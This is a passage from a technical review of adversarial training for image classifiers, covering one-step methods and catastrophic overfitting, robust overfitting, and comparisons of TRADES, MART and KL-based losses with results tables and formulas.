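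| Training images | Ordinary training, clean | PGD training, clean | PGD training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard images are about as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training, but with PGD training they barely improve the network's performance on new images.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. (The test was Adaptive Auto Attack, a different attack from AutoAttack, so these figures are not directly comparable with AutoAttack scores.)

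Lee and colleagues found a better compromise by softening the labels of hard images instead of removing them. Each image has a difficulty score $s$ between 0 and 1, and its true class receives a target probability of $1-(1-\lambda)s$, while the other classes share the rest. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, an image of medium difficulty ($s=0.5$) has a target of 85% for the true class. This raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% for PGD training and from 54.08% to 55.19% for TRADES, with clean accuracy at most 0.3 points lower. Applying the same total amount of smoothing evenly to all images hardly helped.

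These results may partly explain why friendly training works. Hard images are those a network misclassifies with little or no perturbation, so stopping the attack early leaves them nearly clean. The network can then train on these images, which helps clean accuracy, without having to memorize their worst-case versions.

### Do these findings contradict Mądry and colleagues?

These results contradict a literal reading of the min-max objective, in which every image is perturbed to maximize its loss throughout training. Friendly training does about as well without trying to find that maximum. Mądry and colleagues had already seen a strong attack prevent learning when they trained their smallest MNIST networks with PGD. The later work shows that strong attacks can also be a problem in early epochs and on hard images.

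A weak attack can still miss perturbations that would fool the network, which was their main reason for using a strong one. This happened with the two-step networks of Qin and colleagues. Friendly training avoids this risk because it uses all its steps on any image that the network still classifies correctly. Robust error counts each misclassified image once, however high its loss, so the training attack has to be good at finding mistakes but doesn't have to maximize the loss on them.

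The exceptions also seem to weaken as the perturbation budget shrinks. Wang and colleagues found that weak early attacks helped less at 2/255 than at 8/255. Lee and colleagues found that removing the hardest tenth of the images from PGD training raised robust accuracy by 0.76 points at 8/255 and 0.68 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.34 at 2/255.

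## One-step training and catastrophic overfitting, 2020–2026

PGD training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues this way took about four days on one graphics processor. On ImageNet, only laboratories with large clusters could do it. Several groups therefore returned to one-step attacks, which had failed badly when used for training a few years earlier.

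### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that the backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the image at almost no extra cost. Their "free" adversarial training uses this one pass for both purposes:

1. Compute the loss on a batch of images with the current perturbation δ added.
2. In one backward pass, compute the gradients with respect to the weights and the images.
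3. Update the weights.
4. Move each value of δ by ε in the direction of the image gradient's sign, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat lines 1 to 4 m times on the same batch, then start the next batch from the leftover δ.

Dividing the number of passes through the data by m kept the total computation constant. The attack always lags slightly behind the model because it uses a gradient computed before the weight update.

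Free training with eight perturbation updates per batch (m = 8) brought a wide network on CIFAR-10 to 46.8% accuracy under PGD-20 and 86.0% on clean images in 785 minutes. Training with seven PGD steps took 5,418 minutes and reached 45.8% under PGD-20 and 87.3% on clean images. With m = 2, free training reached only 33.9% under PGD-20, so the perturbation seems to need several updates per batch.

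### FGSM with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training works mainly because its attack does not start at the clean image. They tested this with plain FGSM training and one change. The attack first adds a random number between −8/255 and 8/255 to each value, then takes one gradient-sign step of 10/255 and clips the result to the budget. This costs two forward and backward passes per weight update. (Tramèr and colleagues had tried a randomized one-step attack without success, but with a more restricted starting point and step size.)

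Wong and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 50 PGD steps and ten random restarts:

| Training attack | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
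| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

"Fast is better than free" concluded that one-step training was as effective as PGD training. That holds against the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported in 2017, but PGD-7 training in the paper's own set-up was 4.6 points better than one-step training.

The one-step attack also accounts for only part of the speed-up. Training to 45% robust accuracy took 6.3 minutes with FGSM and 17.5 minutes with PGD-7, while the original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the saving came from a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which cut the number of epochs from 205 to 10.

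FGSM training produced real robustness. Wong and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one with FGSM and one with PGD, and computed their exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1. The FGSM network scored 96.8% and the PGD network 96.7%. On ImageNet at 4/255, FGSM training took 12 hours and reached 30.2% robust accuracy, while free training took 52 hours and reached 31.1%. Clean accuracy was five points lower with FGSM training than with free training.

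### The collapse

Two rows of the table show 0.00% robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues found that such networks were fairly robust earlier in training and then lost all their robustness very quickly, which they named catastrophic overfitting.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks one FGSM training run through catastrophic overfitting. Before the overfitting, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

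Stopping training just before the collapse preserves part of the robustness. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, plain FGSM training with early stopping reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but only 71.1% clean accuracy.

A random start raises the perturbation budget at which catastrophic overfitting begins but does not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it extended the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and that robust accuracy at 10/255 was again zero. Wong and colleagues had suggested that a random start helps by giving the network more varied perturbations, whereas plain FGSM changes every value by exactly ±ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disputed this explanation. They trained with ten-step PGD but forced every value of the final perturbation to ±ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety is not necessary for robustness.

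They argued instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and that FGSM's linear approximation is better over short distances. With a step of size α, the root-mean-square length of a perturbation with d values is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about the length of an FGSM perturbation of 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4%, almost matching the 45.6% reached with a random start (both with early stopping). The formula also explains why training fails with a step of 16/255. A step that large moves every value to the edge of the budget from any starting point, so the perturbation has full length again.

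### How the loss surface bends

The collapse is a sudden form of the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues had described in 2017. It develops roughly as follows:

1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear within the budget. FGSM finds nearly the worst perturbation, and training on it makes the network more robust.
2. FGSM always lands at the same distance from the clean image. Training lowers the loss there, but the network sees no examples from the space in between.
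3. The loss surface starts to bend. Along the attack direction, the loss now rises and then falls again before the edge of the budget, so FGSM steps over the peak and lands on a harmless point.
4. Training on the harmless point lowers the loss there further, which bends the surface more.
5. The peak grows until the network misclassifies images near it. The smaller steps of PGD find these images.

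In *SORA* (2026), Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues found traces of such a peak in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. FGSM with a step of 2/255 sharply reduced the network's accuracy, while a step of 6/255 did little harm. They call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network resists perturbations of some sizes but not others. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) cites a similar explanation, that one-step training overfits because it always uses perturbations of the maximum size.

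Some of the harmless points have a lower loss than the clean image, like the FGSM point in the earlier one-dimensional example. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, calls them abnormal adversarial examples and describes a feedback loop in which a slightly distorted decision boundary produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the boundary further, which produces more of them.

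Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, where even one filter could make the loss highly non-linear around an image.

### Remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed GradAlign, which penalizes the bending directly. It compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point η in the budget:

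$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

This cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. GradAlign trains the model to keep it high, which keeps FGSM close to the best attack. This takes extra computation because the weight update has to differentiate through the gradients. In the original experiments, GradAlign prevented the collapse, including at perturbation budgets where a random start had failed. However, *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments at 16/255 in which training with GradAlign collapsed in all three runs.

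N-FGSM, a 2022 method by Pau de Jorge and colleagues, draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget and does not clip the final perturbation. If the noise ranges up to twice the budget and the step equals the budget, the perturbation is roughly 1.5 times as long as an FGSM perturbation. That is hard to reconcile with the view that random starts help only by shortening perturbations. Without clipping, the perturbation's values also spread over a wide range instead of piling up at ±ε. Such variety may matter for one-step attacks, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion ruled it out only for PGD.

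Lin's method adds a penalty that discourages the network from producing abnormal examples. This interrupts the feedback loop at its start and needs no additional attack steps.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, left the attack unchanged and replaced the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits between the clean and the perturbed image. Because cross-entropy is convex in the logits and its curvature there is at most 1/2, the loss on the perturbed image cannot exceed

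$$L(x) + \Delta^\top \nabla_z L(x) + \tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

where $\nabla_z L$ is the gradient with respect to the logits. Minimizing this bound removes the reward for abnormal examples. Suppose there are two classes and an attack changes the logits from (1, 0) to (3, 0), with the true class first. Cross-entropy falls from 0.313 to 0.049, but the bound is 0.313 − 0.538 + 1 = 0.775, so training now opposes the change. The bound applies only to the perturbation that the attack found, though, and says nothing about worse ones elsewhere in the budget.

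SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the step size to the curvature of the loss. It calls itself second-order, but it estimates the curvature from two gradients that one-step training already computes, so it costs almost nothing extra. For each batch it does the following:

1. Add random noise to the images and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss there.
2. Draw a separate step size for every value, between 0 and a limit $\alpha^*$, and move the value that far in the direction of the gradient's sign.
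3. Update the weights on the result, and keep the image gradient $g'$ from the same backward pass.
4. Compute the ratio $\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g' / \|g\|_1$ and update its running average $v$.
5. Set the limit for the next batch to $\alpha^* = \alpha_0/(1-v)$, up to a fixed maximum. ($\alpha_0$ is a constant.)

The ratio is the slope of the loss after the step divided by the slope before it. If the loss is linear, the ratio is 1 and the limit takes its maximum value. In the one-dimensional example, the slope is 0.2 at the clean input and −0.4 after a step of 1, so the ratio is −2. With $\alpha_0 = 1$, the formula gives a limit of 1/3, which is where the loss peaks. For real images, the loss peaks at different step sizes, but SORA sets one limit for all of them, so that limit can only be right on average.

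The cosine similarity between the same two gradients gives an early warning of catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before a visible gap opened between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented catastrophic overfitting on every dataset and network they tried, using the same hyperparameters throughout.

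### A trigger or a drift?

Two explanations from 2026 consider more than the shape of the loss surface. Zhao and colleagues compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images, so that the network later responds to the trigger instead of the picture. In their account, FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern specific to each class, and the network learns to predict the label from that pattern, which resembles label leaking.

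They tested the idea mostly at 16/255, where FGSM training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10. They kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a loss term that pushes each image's perturbation away from its class average, which brought final PGD-10 accuracy to 34.0%. Penalizing convolutional weights that lie far from their layer's average raised it to 36.2%. Training a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch, which can also remove some backdoors, restored stable training too, but the collapse tended to return.

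One measurement by Zhao and colleagues fits this account poorly. Perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one, even though a trigger that identifies the class should make them more distinct. The researchers answer that, at least for one of their methods, the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) repeated plain FGSM training at 8/255 and saved the network every 100 batches, together with a running average of its weights. Between consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The robustness of the network with averaged weights stayed at 44–46% throughout.

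Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the attack at each point. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its value along this line, while the training loss changed by at most 7.5%. He concludes that the weights drift out of the robust region because the training loss hardly changes in that direction, so it does not pull them back.

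The loss may be less flat than this suggests. Pan's training protocol softens the labels, which keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for a perfect fit, so a change of a few per cent can be a sizeable part of the improvement still possible. Pan's remedy, resetting the weights to their average when robustness drops, fails for plain FGSM training, the case in which he measured the drift. He attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually shifts the average too. A persistent bias means that something is pushing the weights, and that could be a trigger.

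The two accounts are therefore compatible, but they make different predictions. If the network responds to a trigger, adding the average perturbation of one class to clean images of another should shift its predictions towards the first class. The trigger should also appear before robustness falls, which could be tested with checkpoints as frequent as Pan's. If the weights drift mainly because of random noise in the updates, smaller batches should make the collapse happen earlier.

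A useful control for the trigger experiment would also push perturbations away from an average image, but the average of a random group instead of a class. If that prevented the collapse equally well, class information would not be the cause. Pan's data already provide weak evidence against triggers. Images that the network classified with the smallest margins tended to lose their robustness first, and the order was partly the same in an independent run, whereas a class-wide trigger might be expected to make images of the same class fail together. Any such comparison should use one budget and one training method, since the two studies differ in both.

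### How close one-step training now comes to PGD

Papers on one-step methods often use different networks and training schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, re-implemented more than twenty methods and trained them all for 100 epochs with the same settings, three times each and without extra data. The first row below is the fairest multi-step reference because, like the one-step methods, it averages the weights over training. AA stands for accuracy under AutoAttack:

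| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AA | CIFAR-10 minutes | CIFAR-100 AA | Tiny ImageNet AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.7% | 49.9% | 44 | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 | 24.9% | 18.8% |
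| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 | 21.8% | 13.5% |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 | 16.6% | 14.9% |

NuAT penalizes differences between clean and perturbed logits across a whole batch. LIET removes label information during training. FGSM-PGI, proposed in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization*, starts each attack from a perturbation saved in an earlier epoch.

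LIET comes within half a point of PGD training's robust accuracy on all three datasets, in 33–40% of the training time. Its clean accuracy is lower than PGD training's by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on Tiny ImageNet and 7.2 on CIFAR-100. FGSM-PGI is similarly robust, but storing its perturbations raised memory use on Tiny ImageNet to 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for PGD training. GradAlign was slower than PGD training on Tiny ImageNet. NuAT nearly matches PGD training on CIFAR-10 but fails on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

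Pan and Yao also say that one-step methods can surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, one-step methods surpass only PGD training without weight averaging, which scored 44.3% under AutoAttack.

The benchmark makes the unstable methods look safer than they are. For each run, Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so a network that collapsed halfway through training is scored from before the collapse. This is why plain FGSM has 37.3% in the table rather than a score near zero. Choosing checkpoints this way also means that even the one-step methods relied on a multi-step attack to check the network after each epoch.

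Pan's weight resets use that check directly. He combined them with a one-step method that penalizes differences between clean and perturbed logits. The method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the resets, but never with them. With the resets, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.15% on CIFAR-100, where it took about half as long as PGD training.

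## KL divergence compared with cross-entropy, 2020–2026

In the 2020 AutoAttack results, TRADES was about nine points more robust than PGD training. But the two networks differed in training schedule as well as loss. Mądry and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while the TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76. From 2020 on, several groups measured how much of the lead came from the loss.

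### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Robust test accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving as long as training continues.

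The same thing happened on every dataset they tried (budgets are l-infinity, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs):

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting in that it develops over many epochs, usually leaves much of the robustness intact, and affects networks trained with strong multi-step attacks. The network becomes robust on its training images, but less and less of that robustness carries over to new ones.

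TRADES overfits too. When Rice and colleagues ran its code to the end of a long schedule, robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4%. When they gave PGD training the same benefit of early stopping, its best checkpoint reached 57.7% under PGD-20, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES, on what they describe as the same architecture. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the gains of later methods over PGD training.

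They had picked that checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set, which inflates the result, but probably not by much. A ResNet-18 scored 53.1% when the checkpoint was chosen using 1,000 held-out training images and 53.3% when it was chosen using the test set.

None of the usual remedies for overfitting did better than early stopping alone. Smoother learning-rate schedules only made the decline more gradual. On the ResNet-18, Cutout, which masks random patches of the training images, ended at 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, at 50.9%. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. Only combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images gave a clear improvement, reaching 59.8%. Overfitting nearly disappears with far more data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that with 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint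 came at the end of training.

### Weight decay and other settings

Published methods differed in more than early stopping. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) listed the settings used by 21 methods for CIFAR-10. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. The methods also used three values of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small by adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$ to the loss. As *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) explains, too small a $\lambda$ may allow overfitting, and too large a $\lambda$ can make the network fit the data poorly.

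Pang and colleagues retrained a WideResNet-34-10 with different values, keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy each time:

| Training | Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| PGD | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| PGD | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 0.0002 | 84.50% | 54.60% | 50.94% |
| TRADES | 0.0005 | 84.04% | 57.41% | 53.83% |

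For PGD training, weight decay changes robust accuracy by almost six points but clean accuracy by less than 0.3, so someone tuning it on clean images would hardly notice the effect. Mądry and colleagues and the TRADES code both used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. PGD training with the larger value beats TRADES with the smaller one, which could be mistaken for evidence that the cross-entropy loss is better. With equal weight decay, TRADES is 1.6 to 2.2 points more robust and 1.6 to 2.0 points less accurate on clean images.

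So most of the nine-point lead came from the way the networks were trained, and about two points are left for the loss.

Batch normalization is another hidden difference. Batch normalization layers rescale a network's internal values, using the current batch's mean and variance in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode. TRADES generates its adversarial examples in evaluation mode, while Mądry and Rice used training mode. Across six architectures, switching PGD training to evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.4 points.

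Pang and colleagues also tested friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack soon after it succeeds, on a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy rose by three to four points. Accuracy fell by less than one point under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. Friendly training therefore reduced robustness more than the weaker PGD-10 test showed, although in 2020 it had seemed to raise clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

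### Two training losses and three attack losses

TRADES differs from PGD training in using the KL divergence both to find the perturbation and to train on it. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested these choices separately by combining each training loss with three attack losses. The attack maximized cross-entropy to the true label, the KL divergence from the clean prediction, or the margin loss, $\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y$, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one.

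They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps and a budget of 8/255. All networks had the same weight decay of 0.0005, and a separate validation set determined when to stop. In a second series they added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web images, with labels from an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Their strong test combined two AutoAttack components with a multi-targeted attack, and gave almost the same scores as AutoAttack on two published networks. "PGD-40" is a weaker test that uses the margin loss:

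| Training loss | Attack loss | Clean | Strong test | PGD-40 | Clean, extra data | Strong test, extra data | PGD-40, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% | 53.87% | 90.93% | 58.41% | 61.46% |
| PGD | KL | 88.21% | 48.53% | 50.67% | 91.86% | 56.89% | 59.49% |
| PGD | Margin | 85.12% | 48.79% | 54.72% | 90.01% | 55.18% | 61.53% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 52.76% | 54.19% | 89.12% | 58.98% | 61.25% |
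| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 51.91% | 53.85% | 88.36% | 59.45% | 61.11% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 51.28% | 54.47% | 86.88% | 57.82% | 61.37% |

Without extra data, the best network combines the TRADES training loss with a cross-entropy attack. Changing the training loss from PGD to TRADES raises robust accuracy by 2.0 points with a cross-entropy attack, 3.4 with a KL attack and 2.5 with a margin attack. Changing the attack from cross-entropy to KL lowers robust accuracy by 2.3 points for PGD training and 0.9 for TRADES. The original TRADES is 1.1 points more robust than PGD training because its training loss adds 2.0 points and its KL attack removes 0.9.

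With extra data, the original TRADES does best. The TRADES loss adds 0.6 points under a cross-entropy attack, and switching to the KL attack adds another 0.5.

Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. Gowal and colleagues trained the PGD baseline ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.23 points in robust accuracy, or 0.25 with extra data. Every other row is the better of two runs, judged on the validation set. If those runs vary as much as the baseline, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about a third of a point. The two-point gain from the training loss is then very unlikely to be chance, and the 0.9-point loss from the KL attack is probably real, but the half-point gain with extra data could easily be luck. (Clean accuracy without extra data is noisier still, with a standard deviation of 1.2.)

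Training with the margin attack causes gradient masking. PGD training with this attack has the highest PGD-40 score of the six without extra data, but it loses 5.9 points under the strong test, and 6.4 with extra data. PGD training with a cross-entropy attack loses about three points. The TRADES loss reduces the masking but doesn't remove it. Both PGD-40 and the training attack use the margin loss here, so PGD-40 overestimates the robustness of networks that have adapted to that kind of attack.

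### Why the attack loss matters

The KL attack moves the prediction away from the network's own clean output $p$, while the cross-entropy attack moves it away from the true label. The gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is $q-p$ for KL and $q-e_y$ for cross-entropy, where $q$ is the perturbed prediction and $e_y$ is the one-hot vector for the true label. Both gradients follow the general rule for cross-entropy with soft labels, prediction minus target, which *Adaptive Regularization of Labels* (2019) also uses.

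To get from logits to pixels, both attacks pass their gradient back through the same network. If the two logit gradients point the same way, the attacks take the same step. Here are four cases, with the true class first:

| Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction | KL direction | Cross-entropy direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | 1.00 |
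| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | (−0.3, 0.3, 0) | (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.99 |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.75, 0.16, 0.09) | (0.05, −0.04, −0.01) | (−0.25, 0.16, 0.09) | −0.99 |
| (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.15, 0.75, 0.1) | (0.05, −0.05, 0) | (−0.85, 0.75, 0.1) | −0.99 |

KL divergence and cross-entropy push the attack in the same direction when the network is certain of the right answer, because KL divergence from a one-hot target equals cross-entropy, as *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification* (2022) shows. The two directions are also nearly the same once the attack has begun to move an image away from its true class.

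The KL and cross-entropy attacks move in almost opposite directions when the initial noise happens to make the true class more probable. The KL attack then continues in that direction, making the network more confident in the right answer. This increases KL divergence nearly as much as a successful attack does. With two classes and a clean prediction of (0.7, 0.3), moving to (0.95, 0.05) gives a divergence of 0.32, and moving to (0.3, 0.7) gives 0.34. If the network misclassifies the clean image, a KL attack can correct the mistake.

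A KL attack therefore probably makes some harmless changes instead of harmful ones. That would explain why PGD training with a KL attack has the highest clean accuracy without extra data and the lowest robust accuracy, because many of its training images would be easier than they should be. It may also explain why the KL attack does relatively better with extra data. Networks trained with extra data are more accurate, so their clean predictions are presumably closer to the true labels and the two attacks agree more often. Another possible reason is that some of the extra images have wrong labels, which affect a cross-entropy attack but not a KL attack, because a KL attack doesn't use labels.

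### Attack steps and budget

Gowal and colleagues also varied the number of attack steps in PGD training:

| Attack steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.31% | 87.84% | 87.98% | 86.32% | 84.85% | 85.90% |
| Robust | 33.48% | 47.75% | 47.91% | 50.05% | 50.80% | 51.31% |
| Robust, extra data | 41.79% | 53.93% | 55.49% | 57.93% | 58.41% | 58.87% |

Qin and colleagues had found different results in 2019 with the same architecture. Their two-step network had no robustness, and going from four to sixteen steps gained only 0.2 points, compared with 3.4 here. Early stopping may account for the first difference, since it can keep a checkpoint from before a collapse. The second difference has more than one possible cause, because the step size changed too. The attack could move each value by a total of 10/255 with one, two or four steps, 14/255 with eight, and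 29/255 with sixteen. Some of the gain may come from this longer reach and not from the extra gradient computations.

A slightly larger perturbation budget during training improved PGD training about as much as switching to TRADES. PGD training at 9.6/255, tested at 8/255, reached 51.81% robust and 83.60% clean accuracy, compared with 51.91% and 82.74% for TRADES at the standard budget. But TRADES also improved, to 52.80% robust accuracy, when trained at 8.8/255. With extra data, larger budgets improved PGD training by at most 0.4 points and made TRADES worse.

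### Does TRADES still beat early-stopped PGD training?

Gowal and colleagues conclude, contrary to Rice and colleagues, that TRADES is better even when both methods stop early. The published early-stopped PGD network scores slightly higher on AutoAttack than the original TRADES network (53.42% against 53.08%), but it is a WideResNet-34-20, twice as wide as the TRADES network. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network of that size with PGD, they got 52.91%, about two points more than with their WideResNet-28-10. In both sets of matched experiments, TRADES has one to two points more robust accuracy than PGD and about two points less clean accuracy.

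Other changes affect robust accuracy as much. Averaging the weights over training raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by up to 1.5 points. It also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of when to stop matters less. Training without weight decay lowered robust accuracy by 5.1 points. With more unlabelled images, robust accuracy rose from 57.29% at 200,000 images to 59.12% at 500,000, then fell to 58.89% at a million, probably because the later images resemble CIFAR-10 less.

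Gowal and colleagues then combined TRADES, weight averaging and the smooth activation function SiLU. On a WideResNet-34-20, this gave 56.8% robust accuracy under their strong test, almost four points more than plain PGD training at the same size. A WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.20% under AutoAttack, and 65.88% with extra data. These networks became the baseline for later work, so a new loss has to beat this tuned version of TRADES rather than the 2019 network.

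### MART

In TRADES, the KL term has the same weight $\beta$ for every image. MART, which Yisen Wang, Difan Zou and colleagues proposed in 2020, gives it more weight on images that the network misclassifies before any attack. With $p$ and $q$ for the clean and perturbed predictions, its loss is

$$-\log q_y - \log\big(1-\max_{k\ne y} q_k\big) + \lambda\,(1-p_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

A cross-entropy attack generates the perturbation. The first two terms of the loss raise the perturbed probability of the true class and lower that of its strongest rival. The third term includes the factor $1-p_y$, which is small when the network gives the true class a high probability on the clean image. With $p$ and $q$ as the clean and perturbed predictions, the gradient of this term with respect to the perturbed logits is $\lambda(1-p_y)(q-p)$, compared with $\beta(q-p)$ in TRADES. The factor is 0.1 for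 an image whose true class has 90% clean probability and 0.9 for one whose true class has 10%, so the same change in prediction contributes nine times as much to the gradient for the second image.

MART's factor $1-p_y$ also depends on the network's weights, so the gradient has a second term, $-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\,\nabla p_y$. Gradient descent on this term raises the clean probability of the true class, most strongly on images whose prediction the attack changes a lot. MART has no clean cross-entropy term to do this.

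Gowal and colleagues found no clear benefit from MART's reweighting. Without extra data, MART reached 51.93% robust accuracy, practically the same as TRADES, but its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower. TRADES with a cross-entropy attack, the closer comparison, reached 52.76%. With extra data, MART reached 58.25%, slightly below PGD training. It also tended to produce moderate gradient masking. One large MART network scored 71.08% under PGD-20 and 60.63% under the stronger attacks, so using PGD-20 alone could overstate its robust accuracy by about ten points.

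### The decoupled KL loss

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, changed the KL term itself. They proved that it is equivalent, for training purposes, to the sum of a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy with soft labels. This follows from its gradients. Let $z$ be the clean logits and $z'$ the perturbed ones. The gradient with respect to a clean logit $z_j$ is

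$$p_j\sum_k p_k\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]$$

The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to a clean logit is that of a squared error between the logit differences on the clean and perturbed images, with each pair of classes weighted by $p_jp_k$. The gradient with respect to a perturbed logit is $q_j-p_j$, the same as for cross-entropy with the clean prediction $p$ as a soft label.

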